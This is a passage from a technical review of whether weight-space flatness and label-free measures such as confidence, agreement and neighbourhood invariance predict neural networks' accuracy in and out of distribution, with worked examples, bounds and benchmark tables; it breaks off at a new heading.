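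Opazo also found an error in a published guarantee that used B to calculate how far an input can move before the loss rises by a given amount. When the training loss is at a minimum, its slope averages zero over the training set, but the slope for a single example need not be zero. In a counterexample with three training examples, moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raised the loss by more than 210 times what the formula allowed. A minimum can be flat on average while the loss on one example is sensitive to small input changes.

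### Why no intervention changes flatness alone

An intervention on sharpness has to change the weights, because sharpness is computed from them. Some changes, such as the rescaling described by Dinh and colleagues, alter certain sharpness measures but leave every prediction the same, so they cannot affect accuracy on any data. All other changes alter the network's predictions and may also alter its confidence, the features it uses and the labels it has memorised. If accuracy then improves, any of these changes could be the cause.

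A gain from SAM or SWAD is therefore evidence that the training method works, but only weak evidence that flatness is the reason. Comparing methods that produce similar flatness, as Ramé and colleagues did, is more informative, because any remaining difference in accuracy must have another source. None of these studies isolated the effect of flatness by comparing networks that differ in flatness but match in ID accuracy, confidence and diversity.

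## Why the two cases might differ: arguments from theory

Experiments cannot show whether an untested property would predict performance on every shift, but a short argument shows that, for some sets of shifts, no shift-independent measure can. Such a measure gives each model one value for all shifts. If one model does better than another on one shift and worse on a second, the measure cannot rank them correctly on both. This does not rule out a useful but imperfect measure, and a version of the argument also applies to in-distribution data.

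### Two shifts that rank models in opposite orders

Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a classifier sees two features. On ID data each feature equals y plus independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the features have means m₁y and m₂y and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, its accuracy is

Φ( (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂) / √(w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂²) )

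where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The first shift reverses the second feature, so that m₂ = −1, as when a background that used to accompany one animal now accompanies the other. The second shift makes the first feature noisier by raising s₁ to 3. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Classifier | Weights | ID | Second feature reversed | First feature noisier |
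|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.2) | 88 | 78 | 66 |
| B | (1, 1) | 92 | 50 | 74 |
| C | (0.2, 1) | 88 | 22 | 85 |

For A on ID data, the formula gives 1.2/√1.04 = 1.18, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88%. A is 28 points more accurate than B after the reversal but 8 points less accurate when the first feature is noisier. A measure that ranks A and B the same way under both shifts is therefore wrong about one of them. Predicting the drop in accuracy instead has the same problem, because A's accuracy drops less than B's under the reversal (10 points against 42) but more under the noise (22.5 against 18.5).

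Flatness does not explain why A and C differ in robustness. They have the same ID accuracy and the same size of weights. Because the two features are interchangeable in the training distribution, they also have the same sharpness on a large training set. Yet their accuracy differs by more than 50 points after the reversal, and by 19 points in the other direction under the noise.

In a larger pool, the limit depends on the share q of model pairs that two shifts put in opposite orders. Any shift-independent measure gets at least q/2 of the pairs wrong on average over the two shifts, so its average Kendall's τ is at most 1 − q. If q is 0.1, this bound is 0.9 and hardly matters. If the two orderings are unrelated, q is 0.5 and the bound is 0.5. The argument does not show how often real shifts reorder models. On many natural shifts, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, so the orderings largely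 agree.

It also does not rule out measures that use information about the shift. Someone who knows that the first feature will become noisy can choose the classifier that relies on it least. *ODD* (2025) describes a line of work that predicts a network's error from unlabelled examples of the new distribution. The entropy of predictions on OOD images, which did well in the comparison by Vedantam and colleagues, uses the same kind of information.

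However, unlabelled data are not always enough. In the example, the noise is easy to detect because the first feature's total variance rises from 2 to 10. The reversal is also detectable, because the two features used to rise together and now move in opposite directions. But reversing the first feature instead of the second would produce the same unlabelled data, and then A would score 22% and C 78%. Choosing between A and C therefore requires some labels, or an assumption about which feature is stable.

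### A guarantee from flatness on ID data

The best-known theoretical link between flatness and ID performance comes from PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern a network with random noise added to its weights. The version in *Rényi Sharpness* starts from a prior P, a distribution over weights fixed before training. Here P is a Gaussian with spread σ around some reference weights w₀. After training, the posterior Q is a Gaussian with the same spread around the trained weights w. In the usual form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

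average error on new data ≤ average error on training data + √( (KL + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

Both averages are over the noise in Q. KL measures how far Q is from P, and for these two Gaussians it equals ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

Flatness matters because a network in a flat minimum keeps a low training error under stronger noise, which allows a larger σ and therefore a smaller KL. Trying 20,000 preset values of σ loosens the bound only slightly, because it changes ln(m/δ) to ln(20,000m/δ). Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, the weights are a distance of 10 from w₀, and δ is 0.05. If the network tolerates σ = 0.1, the last term is 0.22, so its error on new data is at most 22 points above its training error. If it tolerates only σ = 0.05, the limit is 45 points.

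The argument holds only if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Otherwise, a low training error under noise implies nothing about the error on new data.

### Adding a term for the shift

The bound that Cha and colleagues proved for SWAD deals with this by adding a term. It comes from a different kind of argument, which covers the weight space with small regions, but flatness plays a similar part. In the simplified form that Ramé and colleagues give,

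OOD error ≤ ½ Div + highest training loss within distance γ of the weights + complexity term

The middle term is small at a flat minimum. ½ Div is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images. If the training images are all photographs and the test images are all sketches, with no overlap, ½ Div is 1. The bound then allows an error of 100% however flat the minimum is.

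Ramé and colleagues object that flatness does not reduce the divergence, so it lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large or absent. This is a good reason to doubt that flatness is especially helpful against distribution shift, but it does not explain why flatness would rank models well on ID data and badly on OOD data. The divergence depends only on the two distributions, so it adds the same constant to every model's bound. If the bounds were close to the true errors, flatness would rank the models equally well in both cases. The contrast can arise only because the bound is looser for some models than for others.

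The divergence also depends only on the images. If the correct labels changed but the images did not, the divergence would be zero and the error could take any value, so the bound holds only if the labelling rule stays fixed. The older bound that Vedantam and colleagues tested has an extra term, λ, to account for such changes.

### A bound that ties sharpness to the shift

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, argue that flatness can help with the shift itself. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells. A model has robustness constant ε if its loss on a training example differs by at most ε from its loss on any other example in the same cell. With probability at least 1 − δ,

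OOD loss ≤ training loss + M·d + 2ε + 3M√( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n )

Here M is the highest possible loss and n is the number of examples. The distance d is the sum over all cells of the difference between the share of training examples and the share of OOD examples in the cell. If a shift moves examples only within their cells, d stays at zero and only ε limits how much the shift can raise the loss.

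A second theorem gives an upper limit on ε that rises with sharpness, which Zou and colleagues define as the trace of the Hessian times the squared length of the weight vector. A flatter model therefore has a better guarantee against small movements of the data. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and only the output weights are trained. The loss must be convex in the network's output, and its curvature must change smoothly with the input inside each cell. The training example with the highest loss in a cell must also lie close to a minimum of the loss over inputs. Even then, the limit holds only with some probability over the random weights. Zou and colleagues prove similar relations for ridge regression and a two-layer diagonal network, and say that a general theorem is still missing.

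The bound still includes the distance d. Larger cells reduce d because fewer examples leave their cell, but they can increase ε because the loss can vary more within a cell. The last term can also make the bound too large to be useful. In one simulation by Zou and colleagues, n is 500 and K is 1,000, which makes that term about 5M at 95% confidence, five times the highest possible loss. They use the simulation to show that their bound is tighter than an older one and does not grow with model size, but a bound can have both properties and still be uninformative about any particular model.

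In line with the theory, flatter networks in their experiments had higher OOD accuracy on rotated digits, on PACS and on the tumour images of Camelyon17. But they tested only 18 networks on Camelyon17, and for both PACS and Camelyon17 they measured sharpness only in the final layer. Vedantam and colleagues tested far more networks, using a different measure, and found only a weak correlation.

Zou and colleagues also report that a stronger penalty on the weights gives ridge regression a flatter minimum and a smaller rise in loss when the true relationship rotates. Part of the smaller rise may occur simply because the penalty makes the model's predictions weaker. Suppose the true weights have length 1 and the penalised model learns only half of each. Its squared error is 0.25 without a shift and 2.25 once the true weights point the opposite way. For a model that learned the weights exactly,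 the error goes from 0 to 4. The penalised model is therefore better after this shift but worse without one.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Even if flatness protects against small movements of the data, other shifts change the data in a different way. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish two kinds. Under diversity shift, the test data contain feature values that never appeared in training, such as pencil strokes for a network trained on photographs. Under correlation shift, the same values appear in both, but their relation to the label changes. If p and q are the training and test distributions, and z stands for features that do not determine the label, the amounts of each are

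D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values that occur in only one distribution

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values that occur in both

D_div and D_cor both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half of all digits are red and half green in both the training and test distributions. In training, 10% of red digits and 90% of green ones belong to the first class. In testing, 90% of red digits and 10% of green ones do. D_div is 0 because both colours occur in both distributions. For each colour, each of the two class probabilities changes by 0.8, so D_cor is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8.

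Nobody knows p and q for real datasets, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which distribution an example comes from, then estimate the densities of the features it learns. For coloured digits much like these, they estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 and no diversity shift. When they instead added blue to the test digits and left the correlation unchanged, they estimated a correlation shift of 0 and a diversity shift of 0.93.

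In the example with classifiers A, B and C, reversing the second feature is a correlation shift. Making the first feature noisier combines both kinds of shift, because it produces extreme values that were rare in training and also makes any given value weaker evidence about the label. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction, and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable correlated with both the misleading feature and the label.

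Weight averaging shows why a method that helps with one kind of distribution shift may not help with another. In the analysis by Ramé and colleagues, it reduces the variance, which grows with diversity shift, but not the bias, which grows with correlation shift.

Ye and colleagues compared 15 methods for OOD generalisation with ordinary training, on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. No method did consistently better than ordinary training on both kinds of shift. The table shows accuracies in per cent for some of the methods. PACS and Terra Incognita have mainly diversity shift, while the coloured digits and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, have mainly correlation shift.

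| Method | PACS | Terra Incognita | Coloured digits | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.5 | 42.6 | 29.9 | 87.2 |
| RSC (suppresses the features the network relies on most) | 82.8 | 43.6 | 28.6 | 85.9 |
| IRM (seeks features with the same relation to the label in every training domain) | 81.1 | 42.0 | 60.2 | 85.4 |
| VREx (evens out the loss across training domains) | 81.8 | 40.7 | 56.3 | 87.3 |

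IRM doubles the accuracy on coloured digits but is slightly worse than ordinary training on the other three datasets. RSC shows the reverse pattern. The evidence is weaker for correlation shift, because the large gains appear only on the coloured digits, a toy dataset, and Ye and colleagues used the test domain to choose the settings for it.

The kind of shift also does not determine whether the ranking of models changes. Ye and colleagues found a noticeable correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which people can hardly tell apart. Yet ImageNet accuracy still predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly.

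### The right measure of flatness depends on the task

The theory of flatness is not secure on ID data either. Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this with a diagonal linear network, a model simple enough to work out by hand. It predicts the sum of βᵢxᵢ, and each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. The loss is the squared error. Assume that the training data are whitened, meaning that the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale, and that the network fits them exactly. Apart from a constant factor, the curvature of the loss in uᵢ and vᵢ is then the matrix

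[ vᵢ²  uᵢvᵢ ]
[ uᵢvᵢ  uᵢ² ]

with no interaction between different values of i. Its eigenvalues are uᵢ² + vᵢ² and 0. Average-case sharpness depends on the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ² over all i, and worst-case sharpness on the largest one. Both therefore change with the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described.

Adaptive sharpness removes this dependence by scaling the perturbations. Multiplying the perturbations of uᵢ by √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and those of vᵢ by √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|) makes both diagonal entries |uᵢvᵢ| = |βᵢ|, and the eigenvalues become 2|βᵢ| and 0. (Andriushchenko and colleagues print the two factors the other way round, but their result requires this order.) Average-case sharpness is then proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness to the largest |βᵢ|. The more common choice, scaling each perturbation by the size of its own weight, gives βᵢ² in place of |βᵢ|.

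The measures can disagree about which of two solutions is flatter:

| Measure | β = (2, 0, 0, 0) | β = (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average case: sum of \|βᵢ\| | 2 | 4 |
| Worst case: largest \|βᵢ\| | 2 | 1 |
| Average case, scaled by weight size: sum of βᵢ² | 4 | 4 |
| Worst case, scaled by weight size: largest βᵢ² | 4 | 1 |

Average-case sharpness is the right measure when the true solution is sparse, with most coefficients at zero, because a small sum of |βᵢ| then suggests good generalisation. Worst-case sharpness is low when the coefficients are even, so it is better suited to a dense solution with many coefficients of similar size. The training loss is the same for both solutions, so choosing between the measures requires knowledge of the task.

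The derivation has a gap, because only one β fits fully whitened data, which leaves no second solution to compare it with. The average-case result still holds, because the trace depends only on the scale of each feature, not on correlations between features. The worst-case formula is only an approximation when several solutions exist.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 such networks on a task with 200 coefficients, 90% of them zero. Average-case sharpness with the right scaling, a measure derived for the task, predicted the test loss imperfectly even in this simple model, with a τ of about 0.8. The correlation was weaker without the scaling. Worst-case sharpness sometimes ranked the networks in the opposite order.

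### What the impossibility result proves

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general limit for overparameterised networks, which can fit their training data in many different ways. Its first main theorem concerns estimates of a network's error that use only the trained network and its training set.

Suppose, for example, that a network can label 1,000 images in every possible way, the true labels are chosen at random, and the network is trained on 500 of the images. One learning algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same labelling, which happens to be the true one, so its error is 0. Another fits the 500 training labels and in effect guesses the rest, so it mislabels about 250 of the 1,000 images, an error of 25%. In both cases, an estimate of the error has to rely on a network and a training set that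 the network fits perfectly. Nothing distinguishes the two cases, so the estimate must be the same for both. The best single estimate is 12.5%, which is off by 12.5 percentage points in each case.

The theorem generalises this to any class of models whose VC dimension, the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way, is large and at least twice the number of training examples. Any estimate of this kind is then off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and task. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem covers many published bounds, including some based on flatness, but accept that others may disagree.

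Knowing the learning algorithm does not remove the problem. The second main theorem shows that, in this setting, an algorithm that does well on some tasks must do badly on others, and the training set may not be enough to tell which kind of task it is. For one family of problems in arithmetic modulo 11, the true error is either 0 or about 0.91, and every method of estimating it is off by at least 0.45 more than 40% of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss between the two possible errors.

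These results cover all possible tasks, including ones where the labels have nothing to do with the images, so they do not show that flatness fails on CIFAR-10. Gastpar and colleagues say that a measure may work well for ordinary training from random weights on natural data, and suggest that anyone proposing a bound should state which tasks or algorithms it is meant for. The theorems also concern the size of the error, whereas the sweeps by Jiang and colleagues mostly scored rankings. The theorems do not apply to error measured on held-out data, which uses additional labels.

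But the ordering argument also applies to rankings on ID data. Suppose two networks fit the same training set but disagree on other images. Either one could be right, depending on the task, so a measure based only on the networks and the training set must be wrong for one of the two tasks. The ID case differs because more data helps. A large enough sample from the training distribution would determine the ID accuracy of classifiers A, B and C to any desired precision, but no amount of it would reveal which feature will change later.

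### Study design as a rival explanation

All of this explains how a real contrast could arise. The contrast in the literature may also come from the way researchers ran the two best-known studies, which differ in almost every respect:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Fridovich-Keil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | One family of small convolutional networks, with seven settings varied systematically | Pruned networks of three architectures, and 66 ImageNet models including CLIP |
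| Training loss | The same for every network | Not held fixed |
| Outcome | Generalisation gap on ID data | Accuracy on shifted data |
| Score | Rank correlation | R-squared |
| Flatness | Measured in several forms | Not measured |
| Standard | Best average among about 40 measures | Best predictor on every shift |

Most of these differences favour the ID result, because a uniform pool leaves out much of the variation that made sharpness fail in later studies. The last two rows matter most. A study that did not measure flatness could not have found that it succeeds, and flatness would probably have failed the standard of being best everywhere on ID data too.

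A fairer comparison keeps the design and changes only the test data. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, using a sweep modelled on Jiang and colleagues' sweep. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and varied settings such as the optimiser, learning rate, dropout and weight decay. They computed each measure from the original CIFAR-10 data alone and related it to the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on ordinary, corrupted or gradually perturbed test images.

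Sharpness again looked promising on ordinary test images. It was also among the best individual measures for choosing a network with a small gap on the altered images, along with measures of how strongly the loss responds to changes in the input. But measures that worked on ordinary images did not reliably work on altered ones. Some measures with little relation to the ID gap were more informative about the gap on altered images, and the best family of measures depended on the architecture. The contrast between the two cases therefore looks much weaker when sharpness is included, although no measure was reliable throughout.

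The study covers only artificial changes to small images, and a network with a small gap can still have low accuracy. In their main test of model selection, Nakai and colleagues mostly avoided the second problem by keeping only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, though they had not set that threshold in advance.

Study design cannot explain every difference between the two cases, because one appears within a single set of models. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the same CLIP models, with the same sharpness measure and score, on both in-distribution and OOD data. Flatness was almost unrelated to error on ImageNet but was associated with higher error on most of the OOD data. The ordering argument allows this kind of disagreement.

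## Analysing robustness with several metrics

The same models can rank in opposite orders under two shifts, and then no shift-independent measure can predict both rankings. Adding more such measures does not solve this, because a fixed weighted sum of eight shift-independent measures is also shift-independent. Using several metrics helps only if their weights depend on the kind of shift, or if some of them use data from the new distribution. Either way the analysis needs care, because trying many metrics will usually turn up one that seems to work.

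### The procedure

The problems in earlier studies suggest five steps:

1. Describe each shift before looking at the results, for example by the frequencies it alters or by whether it changes how features relate to the label. A description invented afterwards can fit whichever metric happened to win.
2. Report every metric on every shift, including the direction of the relationship, because averages over shifts hide failures.
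3. Remove what ID accuracy and the training recipe already explain.
4. Fit a few metrics together, with weights that may differ between the kinds of shift described in step 1.
5. Test the fitted formula on shifts and model families left out of the fit.

For step 3, one can fit

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = a_recipe + b · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + c · metric

with a separate constant a for each training recipe. The metric adds information only if c is clearly different from zero. Without the separate constants, a metric could succeed merely by distinguishing adversarially trained networks from the rest.

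Controlling for ID accuracy can change the conclusion completely. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.8 with OOD accuracy and 0.9 with ID accuracy, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. On its own the metric has an R-squared of 0.64. With ID accuracy held fixed, its correlation with OOD accuracy is

(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.9²)) = −0.05

so it adds almost nothing.

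Step 5 is a real test only if the left-out cases are of a different kind from the rest. Leaving out Gaussian noise but keeping impulse noise proves little, because both are mostly high-frequency. Averaged CLIP models of the same architecture are also similar to each other, so they should all be left out together.

### How good the best useless metric looks

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues published a table of 168 fits for pruned CIFAR-10 networks, one for each combination of their eight metrics, seven shifts and three groups of pruning methods. For each shift and group, they highlighted the metrics with the highest R-squared. Picking the best of eight metrics overstates how well the chosen one fits.

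Suppose there are ten models and a metric that has nothing to do with their accuracy. If both quantities are normally distributed, the probability that their correlation is smaller in size than r is

F(r) = (35/16) · (r − r³ + 3r⁵/5 − r⁷/7)

For one useless metric, the median R-squared is about 0.06. With eight independent useless metrics, the best correlation is below r only if all eight are, which has probability F(r)⁸. The median of the best is the point where this equals one half:

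F(r) = 0.5^(1/8) = 0.917, so r = 0.574 and r² = 0.33

There is also a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) that at least one of the eight passes the usual 5% significance test, which requires an R-squared of at least 0.40 with ten models.

This problem affects the published figures less than the example. Each figure is an average over three architectures, which lowers the median for the best useless metric to about 0.23 if the architectures are independent. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also highlighted only values above 0.5, which chance would rarely produce. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain their strongest results, such as 0.98 for ID accuracy on brightened images, but it could explain a gap of a few hundredths between the top two metrics.

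Combining metrics increases the risk of a spurious fit. If k metrics are unrelated to robustness, a linear regression of robustness on them across n models has an average R-squared of k/(n − 1). With all eight metrics and ten models, that average is 0.89.

A permutation test can measure this effect for a particular study. The analyst shuffles the OOD accuracies among the models, repeats the whole search for the best metric, and records that metric's R-squared. After a thousand shuffles, the best R-squared from the real data should exceed nearly all the recorded ones. Unlike the formula, this test also works when the metrics are correlated. It cannot show that the best metric will work on another shift, so the procedure still needs the left-out cases.

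### Describing what changed

A name such as "natural shift" gives little information about how the images differ. For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background, lighting or texture. A model's error ratio for a factor is its error on the images with that factor divided by its overall error. For example, a network that mislabels 24% of all images and 48% of those with unusual texture has an error ratio of 2 for texture.

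One vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios just above 2 for texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subcategories, such as a particular breed of dog. It performed well on unusual poses and bright images. Such profiles reveal side effects of training. In controlled runs with ResNet-50, randomly changing the colours of the training images made the network more robust to changes in colour and darkness but less robust to changes in pose. Whether this augmentation improves robustness therefore depends on which factor shifts.

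Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also related the factors to whole datasets. Across models, the error ratio for texture had a correlation of 0.93 with the error ratio on ImageNet-R and 0.98 with that on ObjectNet. For greyscale images, the strongest correlation was with colour, at 0.79. These correlations are probably too high, because all of a model's ratios are divided by the same overall error. Suppose two networks both mislabel 40% of images with unusual texture and 60% of drawings, but have overall errors of 20% and 10%. Their ratios are 2 and 3 for the first network and 4 and 6 for the second, so the ratios rise together even though the networks have the same error rates on both kinds of image. Some factors also have very few images. Going by annotators' notes, "multiple objects" was the main difference in only 41 images, so the error rate measured on them has a sampling error of about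 eight percentage points.

Shifts also differ in strength, and the settings of different distortions are not comparable. No conversion exists between a blur radius and a noise level. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put them on one scale by measuring how much harder each distortion makes recognition for people:

Δ = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

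The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If people average about 95% on undistorted images and 80% on blurred ones, and the standard deviation on undistorted images is 0.5 on the logit scale, then Δ = (1.39 − 2.94)/0.5 = −3.1.

Xu and colleagues calculated this for 65 combinations of distortion and strength. A clustering method divided the results into four groups: almost undistorted, near-OOD, far-OOD, and an extreme group in which people did no better than chance. They then compared models' mistakes with people's. Convolutional networks' mistakes were more human-like than those of vision transformers in the near-OOD group, but less human-like in the far-OOD group. Vision-language models ranked high in both groups.

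Averaging over all distortion strengths would have mixed these two opposite rankings. The rankings concern which mistakes a model makes rather than how many, and only four people saw each distorted condition. Still, the scale could be used to check whether any given metric predicts accuracy equally well on easy and hard distortions.

### Neighbourhood invariance

In their 2024 survey, Yu and colleagues divide OOD evaluation methods by whether they require labelled test data, unlabelled test data or none. Flatness and the other shift-independent measures require none, so they give a model the same score for every shift. A method that uses unlabelled images from the new distribution can score the same model differently on each shift.

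Neighbourhood invariance is one of the simplest such methods. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, introduced it under the name in their title. For images it works as follows:

1. Make ten altered copies of each unlabelled image with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotation or a shift in contrast.
2. Classify the copies.
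3. Find the most common label and the share of the copies that received it.
4. Average this share over all the images.

If a network labels seven of the ten copies of a drawing "golden retriever", the share for that drawing is 0.7. The method never uses the correct label, so a network that labels all ten copies "bus" gets a perfect 1 whatever the drawing shows. The method assumes that a network whose answers stay the same under small changes is usually right.

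The score is enough to rank models. To predict their accuracy, Ng and colleagues fitted a line to models trained on other datasets and tested on the same shifted data, then applied it to the models of interest. Fitting the line does require labels from the shifted data.

The study covered more than 3,000 image and text models. For images, a single measure did well on both ID and OOD data, with an average Kendall's τ between the score and accuracy of 0.792 and 0.750 respectively. However, the score is computed from the test images themselves, whereas flatness is not. Many of the image shifts were also between CIFAR-10 and newly collected versions of it, and ID accuracy ranks models well on those shifts too.

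The result depends heavily on how one alters the images. When Ng and colleagues erased random patches instead of using RandAugment, τ fell to 0.304 on ID data and 0.205 on OOD data. Without labels, one cannot tell which alteration to use. The method also did badly on clinical notes, where τ was at most 0.25 for small convolutional models, regardless of how the sentences were altered, and up to 0.54 for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

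### Confidence, agreement and anchors

Other methods rely on a network's confidence. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, give the formula for average thresholded confidence. The method sets a threshold t so that, on labelled ID data, the share of images with confidence above t equals the network's accuracy. The estimated OOD accuracy is the share of new images with confidence above t. For a network with 76% ID accuracy, t might be 0.6. If 41% of noisy images have confidence above 0.6, the network's estimated accuracy on those noisy images as a whole is 41%.

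This fails if the network becomes overconfident on the new data. One sign of trouble is that it assigns most images to a few classes. Deng and colleagues therefore favour the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predicted probabilities. It is high when a network is confident about each image and uses many classes. It is less reliable when most of the new images really do come from a few classes.

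Agreement methods measure how often models agree with each other on ID and OOD data, which requires no labels, and fit a line relating the two rates. They use this line in place of the accuracy line, which it nearly matches on many shifts.

Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, work with logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The conversion loses information, because different scores can give the same probabilities. ALSA places reference points, called anchors, among the score vectors of labelled ID images. For a new image with scores z, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

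sigmoid( Σⱼ pⱼ · exp(−vⱼ² · d(z, aⱼ)²) )

Here aⱼ is the position of anchor j, d is the cosine distance, pⱼ determines whether the anchor raises or lowers the estimate, and vⱼ controls how quickly its influence fades. The sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability. Training adjusts aⱼ, pⱼ and vⱼ until the formula matches which ID answers were right. The predicted accuracy is the average probability over the new images.

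ALSA's estimates were off by 1.0 percentage points on Amazon reviews with a changed mix of groups, compared with 2.1 points for the best older method. On Office-31, where the source of the images changes, the errors were 7.8 and 11.4 points. But ALSA was less accurate than thresholded confidence on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (off by 4.2 points, compared with 2.3) and on ImageNetV2 (3.2 compared with 0.75).

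### Where these methods fail

In the widest comparison, *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. They count a method as effective on a dataset if its Spearman correlation with true accuracy is above 0.7. The table shows four of the strongest methods. The optimal transport method estimates errors from the cost of turning the predicted probabilities on new images into the label proportions of the ID data.

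| Test data | What changes | Thresholded confidence | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | Optimal transport | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.970 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | New collection | 0.993 | 0.845 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 5 |
| ImageNet-R | Style | 0.742 | 0.859 | 0.926 | 0.885 | 4 |
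| DomainNet | Style | 0.841 | 0.235 | 0.433 | 0.874 | 2 |
| RxRx1 | Laboratory batch | 0.983 | −0.538 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 6 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.513 | −0.637 | 0.668 | 2 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.422 | −0.062 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group only | 0.219 | −0.194 | 0.473 | −0.883 | 1 |
| CelebA | Worst group only | 0.392 | 0.027 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0 |
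| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Worst group only | 0.052 | −0.786 | −0.530 | −0.853 | 1 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, thresholded confidence on 19 and optimal transport on 18. Neighbourhood invariance was effective on 15 of the 27 image datasets. Most methods work on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies mainly tested on, and nearly all fail on the three worst-group datasets. The best predictor therefore depends on the shift, even with unlabelled data.

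In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and the worst-group test images show only blond men, who are rare in the training data. Networks learn to associate blond hair with women, so they confidently label these men "not blond", and a confidence method then overestimates the networks' accuracy. Optimal transport probably fails because of the label proportions. All the test images show blond people, while most ID images do not, so the better a network does, the further its predictions are from the ID proportions and the lower its estimated accuracy. That would explain why the correlation is strongly negative instead of near zero.

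Yu and colleagues checked the role of misleading features by testing five methods on single classes of PACS, where no such feature dominates. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so a narrow test group alone does not cause the failure. The check did not cover optimal transport because they left out methods that need a variety of classes.

Some of the successes are less impressive than they look. ID accuracy alone ranks models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, and thresholded confidence uses ID accuracy to set its threshold. ODP-Bench does not include ID accuracy among its ten methods, so it cannot show how much they add to ID accuracy. The worst-group correlations are also based on only 30 models per dataset, which came from just six pretrained networks.

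The choice of models also matters. ODP-Bench reports correlations for the nuclear norm of 0.260 on ImageNetV2 and 0.325 on ImageNet-R. Deng and colleagues report 0.939 and 0.942 on the same test sets. ODP-Bench used 109 models from one public library, while Deng and colleagues used 180 from another and added 90 vision-language models. A recommendation based on only one pool could be badly wrong for the other.

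### Internal features of a language model

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model's individual answers were right, rather than its accuracy on a whole dataset. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks with two distribution shifts each, such as typing errors, rephrased instructions or a change of language.

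One task is to complete sentences like "When Alice and Bob went out, Bob gave a drink to". The answer is Alice, the name that appears once. Earlier research had found an internal variable in language models that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method, called counterfactual simulation, uses this variable to check a new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the part of its internal state that holds the variable.
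2. Insert that part into the model while it processes other prompts that it is known to answer correctly.
3. Check whether the answers change as they should. If the inserted value means "second", the model should now give the second name each time.

If the insertions have the expected effect, the model has probably handled the new prompt in its usual, correct way. Huang and colleagues rated each method by the probability that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the language of the name task changed, counterfactual simulation reached 0.997, while the model's own confidence reached at most 0.767. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 shifted tasks.

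Counterfactual simulation scored lower than confidence on an instruction-following task with increased length (0.860 against 0.931). Its advantage was small on one version of MMLU, a set of exam questions (0.810 against 0.770), where researchers know little about how the model finds its answers. Researchers have to identify the mechanism before they can use the method, and each prediction requires running the model many times.

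This evidence comes closer to a causal explanation than a correlation across models does, because Huang and colleagues changed the internal variable and observed the effect on the answer. But their shifts altered only details irrelevant to the task, so the model's usual method remained correct. A shift like the one in CelebA, where a feature the model relies on becomes misleading, would be a harder test. The study also explains only which answers one model gets right, not why one model is more robust than another.

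### Good predictors and bad training targets

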